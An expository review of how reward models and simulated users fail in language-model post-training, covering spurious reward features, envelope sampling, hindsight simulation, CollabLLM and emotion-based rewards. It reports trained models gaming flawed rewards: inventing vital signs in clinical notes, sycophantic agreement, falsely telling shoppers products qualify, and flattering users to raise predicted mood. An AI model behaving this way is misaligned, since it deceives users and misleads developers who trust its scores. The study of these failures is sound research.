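The economist Joshua Gans uses a simple formula to show how a reward can look sound and still fail under pressure. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the probability that the reply is truly acceptable, s is a spurious feature that raters reward but that has no real connection with acceptability, and α is the weight on the true part. For Meta's heart reward, s would include saying goodbye.

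In his example α is 0.6 and the model has three possible replies.

| Reply | How often the model gives it | q | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward correlates strongly with acceptability (0.88 across the model's replies), because nearly all the replies are good or mediocre and it ranks those two kinds correctly. But the rare reply gets the highest reward. As the KL penalty weakens, the policy gets closer to giving that reply every time, and acceptability falls from 74.3% to 40%.

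Gans reports only these two endpoints. His formula also gives the values in between, where β is the strength of the KL penalty:

| β | Share of the rare reply | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.552 | 74.3% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.594 | 82.4% |
| 0.04 | 6.1% | 0.617 | 86.1% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 78.4% |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 55.5% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 40% |

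This is a small example of an overoptimisation curve. Training first replaces mediocre replies with good ones, then replaces good ones with the rare bad one. The average reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the replies start getting worse.

Checking a sample of ordinary replies might not help either, because a developer who reviews 50 of them has a 36% chance of never seeing the rare reply.

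### Envelope sampling

*How to Post-Train on a Surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which replies to check. The method is for a developer who has a cheap judge, usually a language model, and can afford accurate labels for only a few replies. The paper calls the judge a surrogate, meaning any cheap substitute for the true reward. The developer labels the chosen replies, uses the labels to correct the judge, and then trains the policy on the corrected judge.

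They measure success by average true reward minus the KL penalty, and prove a limit on how far the result can fall short of training on the true reward itself:

shortfall ≤ (1/2β) × coverage × error

*Error* is the variance of the difference between the repaired judge and the truth, over the kinds of output the developer labels. *Coverage* is the largest ratio of how often a policy might produce an output to how often the labelled sample would include it. If training could make an output common but the sample almost never includes it, coverage is very large and the guarantee is weak.

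The developer doesn't know which policy training will produce. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the truth and the repaired judge both lie within a set distance of the present judge, and consider every policy that a reward within that distance could produce. For each output, they take the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. They then rescale these maximum probabilities to add up to one, which gives the *envelope*. No other way of choosing outputs has a smaller worst-case coverage.

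To sample from the envelope, the developer proceeds as follows:

1. Train a trial policy on the unrepaired judge.
2. Draw outputs from it and calculate the probability it gave to each.
3. Keep the less probable ones more often, up to a fixed limit.

Suppose the trial policy gives three outputs 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and the limit allows at most a twentyfold increase in relative weight. If the limit alone determines the weights, the envelope gives the three outputs 54%, 36% and 9% of the time. The first output is still the most common, but the last is about nine times as common as under the trial policy.

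The original model seldom produces the rare outputs that the judge overrates. The trial policy produces many of them, but it may have stopped producing typical outputs that the judge underrates. The envelope is meant to include both kinds of output.

In a simplified case with K equally overrated bad outputs, the envelope needs on the order of K log K labels to find them all, and no method of independent sampling can do substantially better. If bad outputs make up 1% of what the original model produces, sampling from that model takes about 100 times as many labels.

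### What the experiments found

The main experiment used a small language model that writes clinical notes from doctor–patient conversations. The judge that scored the notes rewarded completeness, including vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, so it also rewarded notes with invented vital signs. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for physicians and supplied the ratings treated as true. The researchers labelled eight notes, had a third model rewrite the judge's instructions using them, and trained the note-writing model with the revised judge.

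| After 128 training steps | Untrained model | Judge repaired with typical notes | Judge repaired with envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, by the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| Quality, by the reference model | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |

After 32 steps, the two repaired judges had produced notes of almost equal quality. The damage appeared later, as expected from the overoptimisation curves. Envelope sampling prevented it, but quality barely rose above that of the untrained model.

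The second experiment tested sycophancy. A model answered quiz questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge favoured agreement. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers could calculate the effect of training exactly without running it. The model initially gave wrong answers 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the judge would raise that to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the rate was still above 33%, but with 256 envelope labels it was 2.1%.

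The assumption behind the guarantee usually can't be checked. Allowing a larger distance makes the assumption more likely to hold but makes sampling harder. In some of the researchers' simulations, step 3 would have discarded hundreds of thousands of outputs for each one it kept. They show that training a second policy with a bonus for rare outputs can replace step 3 in small artificial problems, but not yet in full language models.

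For the clinical notes, they chose settings under which the sampler kept about 80% of its draws, so the envelope stayed close to the trial policy's own output. They also report that labelling the trial policy's outputs directly was enough in both experiments. The envelope did better when the judge overrated several rare outputs to different degrees. Much of the practical benefit therefore seems to come from the simpler step of training a trial policy on the flawed judge and reading its outputs.

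### Compared with a KL penalty and mixed rewards

A KL penalty needs no new labels, but it leaves the error in the reward. Gao and colleagues found that adding one worked like stopping training earlier. It did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. In Gans's example, the best penalty gives about 86% acceptability, but the developer would need to know the acceptability to find that penalty. If the developer instead labels the rare reply and corrects its reward to 0.4, the good reply then has the highest reward. Strong optimisation then gives 90% acceptability, the highest of the three replies.

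Mixing in a second reward can have the same effect if its errors are different. Suppose the second reward gives the two common replies the same scores as the first but gives the rare one no credit for its spurious feature. A weight of just over 5% would put the good reply ahead, because the rare one leads by only 0.02. If the second reward has the same weakness, no weight helps. Meta trained a policy on its heart reward together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the policy still learned to write "Bye! Sending Love!". A pass-or-fail gate, which withholds one reward unless the reply passes another test, would at least stop a high score on that reward from making up for failing the test.

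Gans identifies another problem with mixing. A policy trained hard on one fixed weighting concentrates on the replies that score best under it, which serves people poorly if they would weigh the criteria differently. He suggests keeping the model's replies varied and choosing among several candidates when the user's needs are known. Choosing this way is best-of-N sampling, which Gao and colleagues showed can also overoptimise a flawed score.

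Fresh labels address the error itself. If a developer retrains the reward model on fresh labels k times during training, the reinforcement learning formula implies an extra gain of b × d × log k. Gao and colleagues derived this gain by assuming that a and b stay the same each time, and did not test it.

All of these repairs need labels that are more accurate than the judge's scores, and such labels are hard to get for later effects on the user. At the earlier estimate of 90 students per reply, labelling eight replies would take about 720 students. Envelope sampling also selects replies that a flawed judge may have overrated, so measuring their real effects would mean sending some bad replies to real people.

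## Simulating the consequences before asking for a rating

Real outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers use a language model to simulate them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what a user does after a conversation and how that turns out. A rater reads the simulated consequence before giving an opinion, called a *hindsight rating*.

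In Lang and colleagues' examples, the judge could not see what the assistant had done. Here the rater sees the whole conversation, but without the simulation they would have to predict its consequences, and the conversation can distort that prediction.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a shopper asks a store's chatbot whether a television can play 3D films, and the product data don't include the answer. If the chatbot says yes, the shopper expects to be happy with the purchase and will probably rate the chat highly.

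Liang and colleagues define two values for such a conversation. Each is an average of what the user gains or loses after the conversation, when they act on what it led them to believe. The two values differ in who predicts the result of that action.

- *Foresight value* uses the beliefs that the user holds after the conversation.
- *Hindsight value* uses the beliefs of a simulator that has not read the conversation.

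If the simulator is a language model, the developer can leave the conversation out of its prompt. It then predicts what happens to someone who buys this television, regardless of what the chatbot claimed about it.

Suppose that 30% of televisions with missing data do play 3D films. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. An honest reply leads the shopper to leave, while a false yes leads to a purchase. (These figures are invented.)

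| Whose estimate | Chance that the television is suitable | Value of the honest reply | Value of the false yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 30% | 0 | −0.4 |
| The shopper, after the false yes | 95% | 0 | 0.9 |
| A slightly optimistic simulator | 40% | 0 | −0.2 |
| A very optimistic simulator | 60% | 0 | 0.2 |

Under foresight, the false yes scores higher than the honest reply, and the gap grows as the false yes becomes more convincing. If the shopper becomes 99% sure, the value of the false yes rises to 0.98. Under hindsight, the chatbot gains nothing by being more convincing once the shopper has decided to buy, because its words cannot change the simulator's estimate. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot has no incentive to distort outcomes even when the simulator is inaccurate. In the third row, the honest reply still scores higher even though the simulator is wrong.

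### When the simulator is wrong

The last row is a counterexample to the broader claim that hindsight removes the incentive to mislead. The false yes wins there because it gets the shopper to do something that the simulator overrates, though the false answer isn't what causes the overrating. Hindsight stops rewarding the chatbot for making a given purchase look better than it is, but it can still reward the chatbot for talking someone into the wrong purchase.

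Some kinds of simulation error do more damage than others. Errors that vary randomly from one simulation to the next largely cancel out over thousands of ratings. Overrating every outcome by the same amount, including leaving the shop, does no harm because training depends only on differences between ratings. But if the simulator overrates purchases for every shopper, the chatbot learns to sell to every shopper. Running more simulations would not expose this error, because they would all contain it.

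The problem is worse still when the simulator never generates the harm. Suppose a simulation of what follows a homework chat ends when the student hands in the work. The student gets a better mark if the assistant gives the answer, and the simulation stops before any exam the student might fail. A rater who reads it has more reason to favour the direct answer than one who reads only the chat. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first while expertise gradually eroded. A simulation of one consultation would include the productivity gain but not the loss of expertise.

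Rare harms are easier to handle than harms that never appear in the simulations, which have no effect on training. A harm that appears in 5% of simulations won't affect most ratings, but it still lowers the average.

Liang and colleagues do prove a guarantee, but it concerns how far ahead the rater can see, and it takes the accuracy of the outcomes for granted. They discount the future by a factor γ per step, so that each step counts γ times as much as the one before. After N steps of hindsight, the unseen remainder can shift a comparison by at most

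γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With daily steps, 30 days of hindsight leave less than 4% of the total weight unseen when γ = 0.9, but 73% when γ = 0.99. A month of simulation is therefore enough only if we assume that harms appearing after a month hardly matter.

### The shopping task

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated shopping. Each task offered three products of one kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. Each product had a price and eight features, and a feature could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot had the full product data, but the shopper had to ask about the features and, in some versions, the prices. The shopper had one absolute requirement and sometimes also wanted the lowest price.

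Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and compared the service from two stores' chatbots. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training, either right after the conversations or after the shopper had learned the outcome. In the usual version, called partial hindsight, the shopper learned only about the product they had bought.

The researchers then measured each shopper's true utility:

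- 0 if the shopper bought nothing;
- −1 if the product did not meet the requirement;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

Paying $500 when a suitable product cost $400 therefore scores 0.8. An unsuitable purchase scores lower than buying nothing, so a chatbot that says no product qualifies can score higher than one that makes a sale.

The table gives results for a chatbot built on the small model Llama 2 7B and trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Ratings are on a scale from −1 to 1.

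| Training | Average satisfaction rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the shoppers bought something unsuitable, yet shoppers overall were almost perfectly satisfied. When the researchers used direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of comparisons, immediate ratings did less damage, with a utility of −0.51.

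The last row is the best evidence that a less accurate simulator can suffice. However, the outcome here is a yes-or-no fact about a product. A small model may sometimes get such facts wrong without being consistently biased towards one kind of purchase, and only a consistent bias would reward misleading replies.

In one conversation, a shopper needed a television that played 3D films. Two models qualified, at $1,807 and $1,475. A third cost $953, but its data did not list whether it had 3D support. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that all three qualified, and the shopper bought the cheapest. A chatbot trained with hindsight pointed out the missing information and recommended the $1,475 television.

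The researchers also report a failure that fits the concern about missing harms. A shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot named the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The shopper bought it, for a utility of 0.81. Partial hindsight would show that the racks adjust but not that a cheaper machine existed, so the shopper would have no reason to complain. Oracle hindsight, which reveals everything, would correct this, but nobody has such complete information outside a simulation.

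Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same general pattern. Some of the benefit also carried over to tests unrelated to shopping, though sycophancy barely changed. On hallucination tests, which check for made-up content, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after hindsight training.

### A study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the Llama 3 chatbot on 200 people recruited online. For each of ten scenarios drawn from their test set, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used the one trained with hindsight.

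Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Instead of typing, they selected whether to ask about that feature, ask about prices or make a decision, and the chatbot gave prewritten replies. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

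| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly equal, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The researchers found no significant correlation between immediate rating and true utility among users of the first chatbot.

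The differences in the other rows are large, but the statistical tests treat the participants as independent even though everyone in a scenario had access to the same pre-written replies. The results therefore depend on ten shopping tasks for each chatbot. The outcomes were also staged, since nobody bought or used a television, and the "later" rating came within a session of about five minutes. The study is good evidence that training on simulated outcomes can produce advice that holds up against the facts, but it did not examine how people feel after living with a decision.

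A separate check compared the simulated shopper with real shoppers in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. The model's preferred store matched the majority's choice every time. With only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 74%, and the comparison doesn't show how many people disagreed with the majority.

### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Hindsight simulation covers what happens after a conversation ends. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead simulate the next few turns of the conversation itself. They worry that raters who judge one reply at a time favour an immediate answer over a question that would lead to a better answer later.

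For each candidate reply, a simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation several times. The reward is the average, over these continuations, of

task score + judge's score − min(λ × tokens, 1)

The task score compares the finished work with a reference, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. A language model judge scores how engaging and interactive the assistant was, from 0 to 1. The last term is a length penalty set by λ (lambda). In coding and maths, the penalty for 1,000 tokens is half a point. The researchers used three continuations of at most two further turns each.

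Unlike in real follow-up, a developer can return the user to the same point and try both replies.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes it immediately but also removes common words, which the user did not want. The other asks which options the user prefers. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the first reply higher. The task score alone is zero for both, because the first reply's program is wrong and the second reply contains no program. Simulating two more turns gives the second reply a far higher score, because the user's answer leads to a correct program.

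Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward and compared the trained model with the original, with and without a prompt to ask questions.

| Simulated task | Original model | With the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
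| Interactivity on documents, by an AI judge | 46 | 62 | 92 |

These results come from the most interactive of four trained versions. The gains in finished work are small in absolute terms. On 200 maths problems, this version got eight more right than the prompted model. Interactivity rose much more, but the training reward included a judge's score for interactivity.

The trained model also learned to ask clarifying questions too often. On a separate set of questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. But it directly answered only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%.

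In one study, 201 people each spent at least eight turns writing a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another disliked having to repeat information to the trained one. Participants rated their own documents right after finishing them, so the study shows that the trained model improved the writing session but not whether readers liked the result.

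### Whether simulated users prepare an assistant for real ones

The simulated user in CollabLLM was GPT-4o mini, instructed to be vague, make occasional mistakes and work towards a target document it was given. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one assistant identically except for the simulator. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

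AI judges with access to the user's goal scored each conversation, and these scores served as the reward. The researchers then recruited 283 people for writing tasks modelled on the CollabLLM study and had them compare two assistants' replies at every turn.

| Assistant | Score with the role-played user | Score with the user model trained on real messages | Preferred by people over the untrained assistant |
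|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the other user model | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-played user raised the score by 20 points in conversations with that simulator but brought no detectable benefit for people. A developer who tested both trained assistants only with the role-played user would have rated them equal. Enlarging the model trained on real messages produced a significantly better assistant, but using a larger model for the role-play did not.

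Suh and colleagues used a different assistant and a reward without reference solutions or a length penalty, so their findings don't directly contradict those of Wu and colleagues. But they make it risky to assume that success with a role-played user will carry over to people. On a benchmark of real requests, the two trained assistants differed most in creative writing, role-play and editing, with no significant difference in maths or coding. So the choice of simulator seems to matter most where there is no correct answer to check the reward against.

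*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reviews evidence that role-played users also tend to share a bias towards long, polite and unusually cooperative messages, which makes assistants look better than they are. Training with such users does little to teach an assistant how to respond when someone is curt, confused or unwilling to explain.

An imperfect simulator can still be useful. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that strategies learned with simulated users carried over to real users. But people answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, which the simulator's simple rule for impatience did not predict. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have explained enough, and suggest building this into the next simulator.

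### Outcomes with no right answer

Several groups have also simulated future conversations for emotional support. According to *EmoLLM* (2026), *RLFF-ESC* (2025) rewards replies based on simulated future interactions. *MICA* (2026) combines a reply's immediate progress with later gains in the same simulated conversation, so it doesn't need to simulate separate futures for each reply.

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to CollabLLM. It restores the simulated user's mental state at the moment of a reply, continues the conversation for a fixed number of turns and measures the improvement. Continuing for several turns catches delayed effects that a single turn can miss, but it makes a change harder to attribute to the original reply because later replies also influence the user. The method scores emotional comfort and practical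 guidance separately and gives more weight to the one the simulated user currently prefers. This weighting brings back some of the original problem, since a person who wants comfort may benefit more from guidance.

These methods also lose the main protection of hindsight simulation. A chatbot cannot change whether a television plays 3D films, so the simulator can predict the result of a purchase without reading the chat. But a reply can directly affect the user's mood, so the simulator has to read the reply to predict its effect. A flattering or falsely reassuring reply may then raise the simulated mood just as it would raise a real user's rating. CollabLLM can check results against a reference solution, which the assistant's wording cannot alter, but no such reference exists for a user's mood next week.

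Simulated users may also be too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared psychiatric patients simulated by 17 language models with real people with the same total score on a questionnaire. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On most questionnaires, they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, although basing the simulated patients on real symptom profiles helped. A supportive reply that suits most people but harms those with one severe symptom could do well in training because such people would rarely appear in the simulations.

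*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu et al., 2026) addresses a related weakness, that a single simulated future can miss an important alternative. For each possible action in a negotiation or mediation, its model predicts several responses and gives each a probability, an immediate value and a final value. An agent uses these predictions to choose what to do. It had the best average result on 13 of 15 measures across five simulated environments, and keeping several futures with their probabilities improved outcomes in all five. But the model learned these futures from repeated simulations, so it cannot learn about a harm that those simulations never produced.

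## Rewarding the predicted mood of a simulated user

A developer can ask a language model to predict how a user feels instead of waiting to learn it from a real user. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used such predictions to train a chatbot at the Chinese company Tencent. A simulated user talks to the chatbot about a personal problem while a running score tracks the user's predicted mood, and the final score is the reward.

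### One turn of the conversation

The simulated user comes from another Tencent project, described in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). A language model first invents a character with an age, a job, hobbies and a way of speaking. It then writes a story about something that has gone wrong in the character's life. The story includes a hidden intention, which the character must not reveal, and describes which kinds of reply would raise or lower the character's mood. RLVER uses eight hidden intentions. Some characters want practical advice, for example, while others want sincere praise or reassurance that they did nothing wrong.

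After each reply from the chatbot, the language model DeepSeek-V3 works through a fixed series of questions:

1. What is the reply trying to express?
2. Does it fit the character's purpose and hidden intention?
3. What goes through the character's mind?
4. How does the character feel about the reply?
5. By how much does the emotion score change, from −10 to +10?

The emotion score runs from 0 to 100. A second prompt then produces the character's answer in a tone that suits the new score. The character says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and leaves the conversation if it is very low. Otherwise the conversation stops after a set number of turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

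Wang and colleagues include two conversations with a character whose boss had cut them off in a meeting and said their idea lacked depth. The character's hidden intention was to receive sincere praise and feel supported. The table summarises four replies from each of two trained chatbots. The emotion scores are invented because the paper does not give them.

| Turn | Chatbot that reasons before replying | Score | Chatbot that replies directly | Score |
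|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 40 | | 40 |
| 1 | Says that being shut down in public hurts | 45 | Offers to listen and suggests a meal | 37 |
| 2 | Says the character's view matters and deserved a hearing | 53 | Offers to go through the idea and fix what seems off | 39 |
| 3 | Offers to help prepare for another attempt | 56 | Suggests a sharper pitch for the next meeting | 43 |
| 4 | Praises the character's courage and calls it leadership | 66 | Says to improve the material first, then promises to cheer | 47 |

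With these scores, the rewards would be 0.66 and 0.47. The chatbot with the higher reward never asks what the idea was, so it cannot tell whether the boss's criticism was fair. If the idea did lack depth, the other chatbot's offer to work on it might help the character more at the next meeting.

### Results of the training

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The researchers wrote 500 situations for training and 100 for testing. They compared two algorithms, each with and without written reasoning before the reply. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) runs several conversations from the same starting point and rewards each one relative to their average.

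| | Before training | PPO, no reasoning | PPO, reasoning | GRPO, no reasoning | GRPO, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, average final score | 13.3 | 61.7 | 79.2 | 68.3 | 72.0 |
| Conversations that ended below 10 | 76% | 23% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Everyday chat, average final score | 37.8 | 53.4 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 53.0 |
| Maths | 77.8 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 75.2 |
| Coding | 26.7 | 33.3 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 |
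| Following instructions | 70.4 | 72.3 | 68.6 | 72.1 | 69.7 |

The best version nearly matched the 82.4 that Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on emotional support, and it lost little ability in maths or instruction following.

The emotional-support test used the same simulator as the training, so it measured the same reward on new characters and could not reveal overoptimisation. When the researchers tested the best version with a stricter simulator, in which the simulated user revealed less about its needs, the score fell to 59.6. They acknowledge that the ordinary simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when the reply misses the user's hidden intention.

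Training on the stricter simulator did not help. The resulting model scored only 44.7 with that simulator, perhaps because a weak model received too little positive feedback to learn from. If real people are as reserved as the stricter simulator, making simulated users more realistic could make them harder to learn from.

Training made praise and deep empathy much more common, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. We would also expect this change if the simulator simply gave high scores for praise. In 123 of the 500 training situations, the character wanted either praise or agreement that they were not at fault, and the reward does not depend on whether they deserve it. Another 132 characters wanted a critical analysis or help with self-reflection, so agreement is not always the best strategy.

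### What "verifiable" means here

*RLVER* stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. In maths and programming, a reward is verifiable if a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests on the code. Wang and colleagues call emotion rewards verifiable because the score comes from prescribed reasoning steps that anyone can read, and they describe the process as deterministic. Another researcher with the same model, prompts and settings could therefore recompute the score. But this would only show that DeepSeek-V3 makes the same prediction about an invented character. Unlike a maths reward, which depends on the correct answer, the emotion score does not depend on any real person's mood.

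The prompt also defines the score as a mixture of emotion and engagement that represents whether the character enjoys the current conversation. Even a perfect simulation would therefore measure enjoyment of the conversation, which could differ from how the person feels that evening.

Wang and colleagues cite the score's correlation with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about the quality of relationships such as that between counsellor and client, as evidence of psychological validity. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82, but DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire instead of a client, working from the simulated user's thoughts, which it had also written. DeepSeek-V3 also rated the quality of the conversations, and these ratings correlated with the score at 0.79. When Zhang and colleagues used other language models as the simulator, the rankings of ten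 chatbots stayed similar (correlations of at least 0.84), but these models may share the same biases.

In another check, four human annotators read 100 points in conversations, with the same information as the simulator, and judged whether the user's emotion should rise or fall. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with each other 78.5% of the time. If rises and falls were equally common, 78.5% would be a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The annotators were also judging a fictional character whose wishes they could read, and judging a stranger's mood from chat messages alone would presumably be harder. They did not judge the size of the change, which the reward depends on.

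Zhang and colleagues' ranking of existing chatbots gives another reason for doubt. A version of GPT-4o dated 26 March 2025 scored highest, at 79.9, while the August 2024 version scored 31.8. The March version is probably the one OpenAI restored after withdrawing its flattering April update, and the restored version was reportedly sycophantic too. The March version may also have been better at comforting people, so its score isn't necessarily wrong. But a developer who relied on the score would have had no warning of the sycophancy.

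### Comparing replies to the same message

A final score of 45 may be a good result for a desperate character and a poor one for a cheerful character. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) address this in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, which concerns assistants that help with tasks such as booking a hotel. From the same point in a conversation, their policy writes several replies, and a simulated user reacts to each with one of seven emotions. Positive emotions count as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1. The reward for a reply is its *emotion advantage*:

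(value of this reaction − average value) / standard deviation of the values

If all the reactions have the same value, the researchers discard the group. Otherwise, one of the replies, chosen at random, continues the conversation.

Suppose the policy writes four replies to an angry user and four to a happy one. (The values are invented.)

| User | Reactions to the four replies | Average | Advantage of the reply with a neutral reaction |
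|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | −1, −1, −1, 0 | −0.75 | +1.73 |
| Happy | +1, +1, +1, 0 | +0.75 | −1.73 |

Calming the angry user earns a high reward and dampening the happy user's mood earns a low one, although both users end up neutral. The comparison removes the effect of differences between users. Those differences can also mislead a classifier trained on heart reactions from separate conversations. The comparison also gives each reply its own reward, whereas RLVER's GRPO version compares whole conversations, so a clumsy reply is rewarded too if the conversation ends well.

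If the simulator reacts better to flattery than to candour, the emotion advantage will favour flattery. It also depends only on the next reaction, so later disappointment doesn't affect it. Feng and colleagues partly compensate with a separate reward for completing the user's task by the end of the conversation. They report overall improvements in task success and user sentiment, with mixed effects on how accurately replies conveyed information. In conversations with people, the main differences were in how the assistant repaired misunderstandings, asked for clarification and closed the conversation. Whether a booking is correct doesn't depend on the assistant's tone, so task success provides an independent check that isn't available for emotional support.

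### Separating comfort from guidance

A single emotion score can also fail to distinguish feeling better from thinking more clearly. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* separates the two in NeMo, the method described earlier, which weights emotional and cognitive improvement by the user's current need. NeMo derives this need from the user's *arousal*, or how worked up they are. The idea is that people take in guidance best at moderate arousal, while someone who is very agitated or very flat needs comfort first.

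The weight on cognitive improvement rises and then falls as the user's arousal increases, following a curve that differs between users. Emotional improvement gets the rest of the weight. For example, a simple symmetric curve gives a cognitive weight of 4x(1 − x), where x is arousal between 0 and 1. Suppose one reply improves the emotional score by 10 and the cognitive score by 2, while another improves the emotional score by 2 and the cognitive score by 10.

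| Arousal | Weight on emotional improvement | Weight on cognitive improvement | Reward for the comforting reply | Reward for the guiding reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 2.3 | 9.7 |

An agitated user's simulated reactions therefore teach the policy to comfort, and a calmer user's teach it to guide.

If one score improves and the other worsens, NeMo weights them equally. The paper says this stops a gain in one score from offsetting harm in the other, but the formula does not guarantee that. Suppose a reply soothes a user at arousal 0.6 by 10 points but sets their thinking back by 4. The need-based weights would give −3.4, but equal weights give +3. So for users who are ready for guidance, the rule can score misplaced comfort higher than the need-based weights would.

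In NeMo's own simulator, RLVER scored 74.0 for emotional improvement and 59.8 for cognitive improvement, compared with 61.1 and 56.7 for the base model, so it improved predicted feelings much more than predicted thinking. NeMo scored 88.9 and 69.3. Replacing its changing weights with fixed equal ones cut its average of the two scores from 79.1 to 74.5, so adapting the weights to the user's need helped within the simulation.

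NeMo's lead over RLVER shrank from 12.2 points to 3.5 when the researchers changed the simulated users' arousal curves, which suggests that part of the lead depended on the training simulator. Four annotators compared complete conversations and preferred NeMo's on most dimensions. Another test used a dataset of counselling dialogues and graded the text of the replies, so it did not measure whether anyone felt better.

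### Simulated and real reactions

Researchers have compared simulated users with people most thoroughly in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour and feedback, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the assistant made a mistake they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. They also rated conversations too favourably, with GPT-5.1 overestimating the overall rating by 18% of the scale.

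Simulated users who show too little frustration could distort training, because replies that annoy real people would lose too little reward. Ratings that are too high by the same amount for every reply would not affect training. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were also more polite, using polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for real users.

There is less evidence about distress. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), peer supporters tried a simulated client. Two described it as unusually cooperative or emotionally stable for a distressed person, though others found its emotional content believable enough to keep talking to it.

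Training a model specifically to simulate users may help. In *HumanLM* (2026), 111 people each wrote a response to a Reddit post and then compared it with simulated ones. A simulator trained to represent people's inner states was more likely than ordinary alternatives to match their opinion and the strength of their emotion. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used 909 real conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. Its trained simulators' ratings correlated better with the real users' ratings than those of simulators that were only prompted. But specialised training doesn't guarantee an accurate simulator, since the four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested scored between 47 and 67 on their index.

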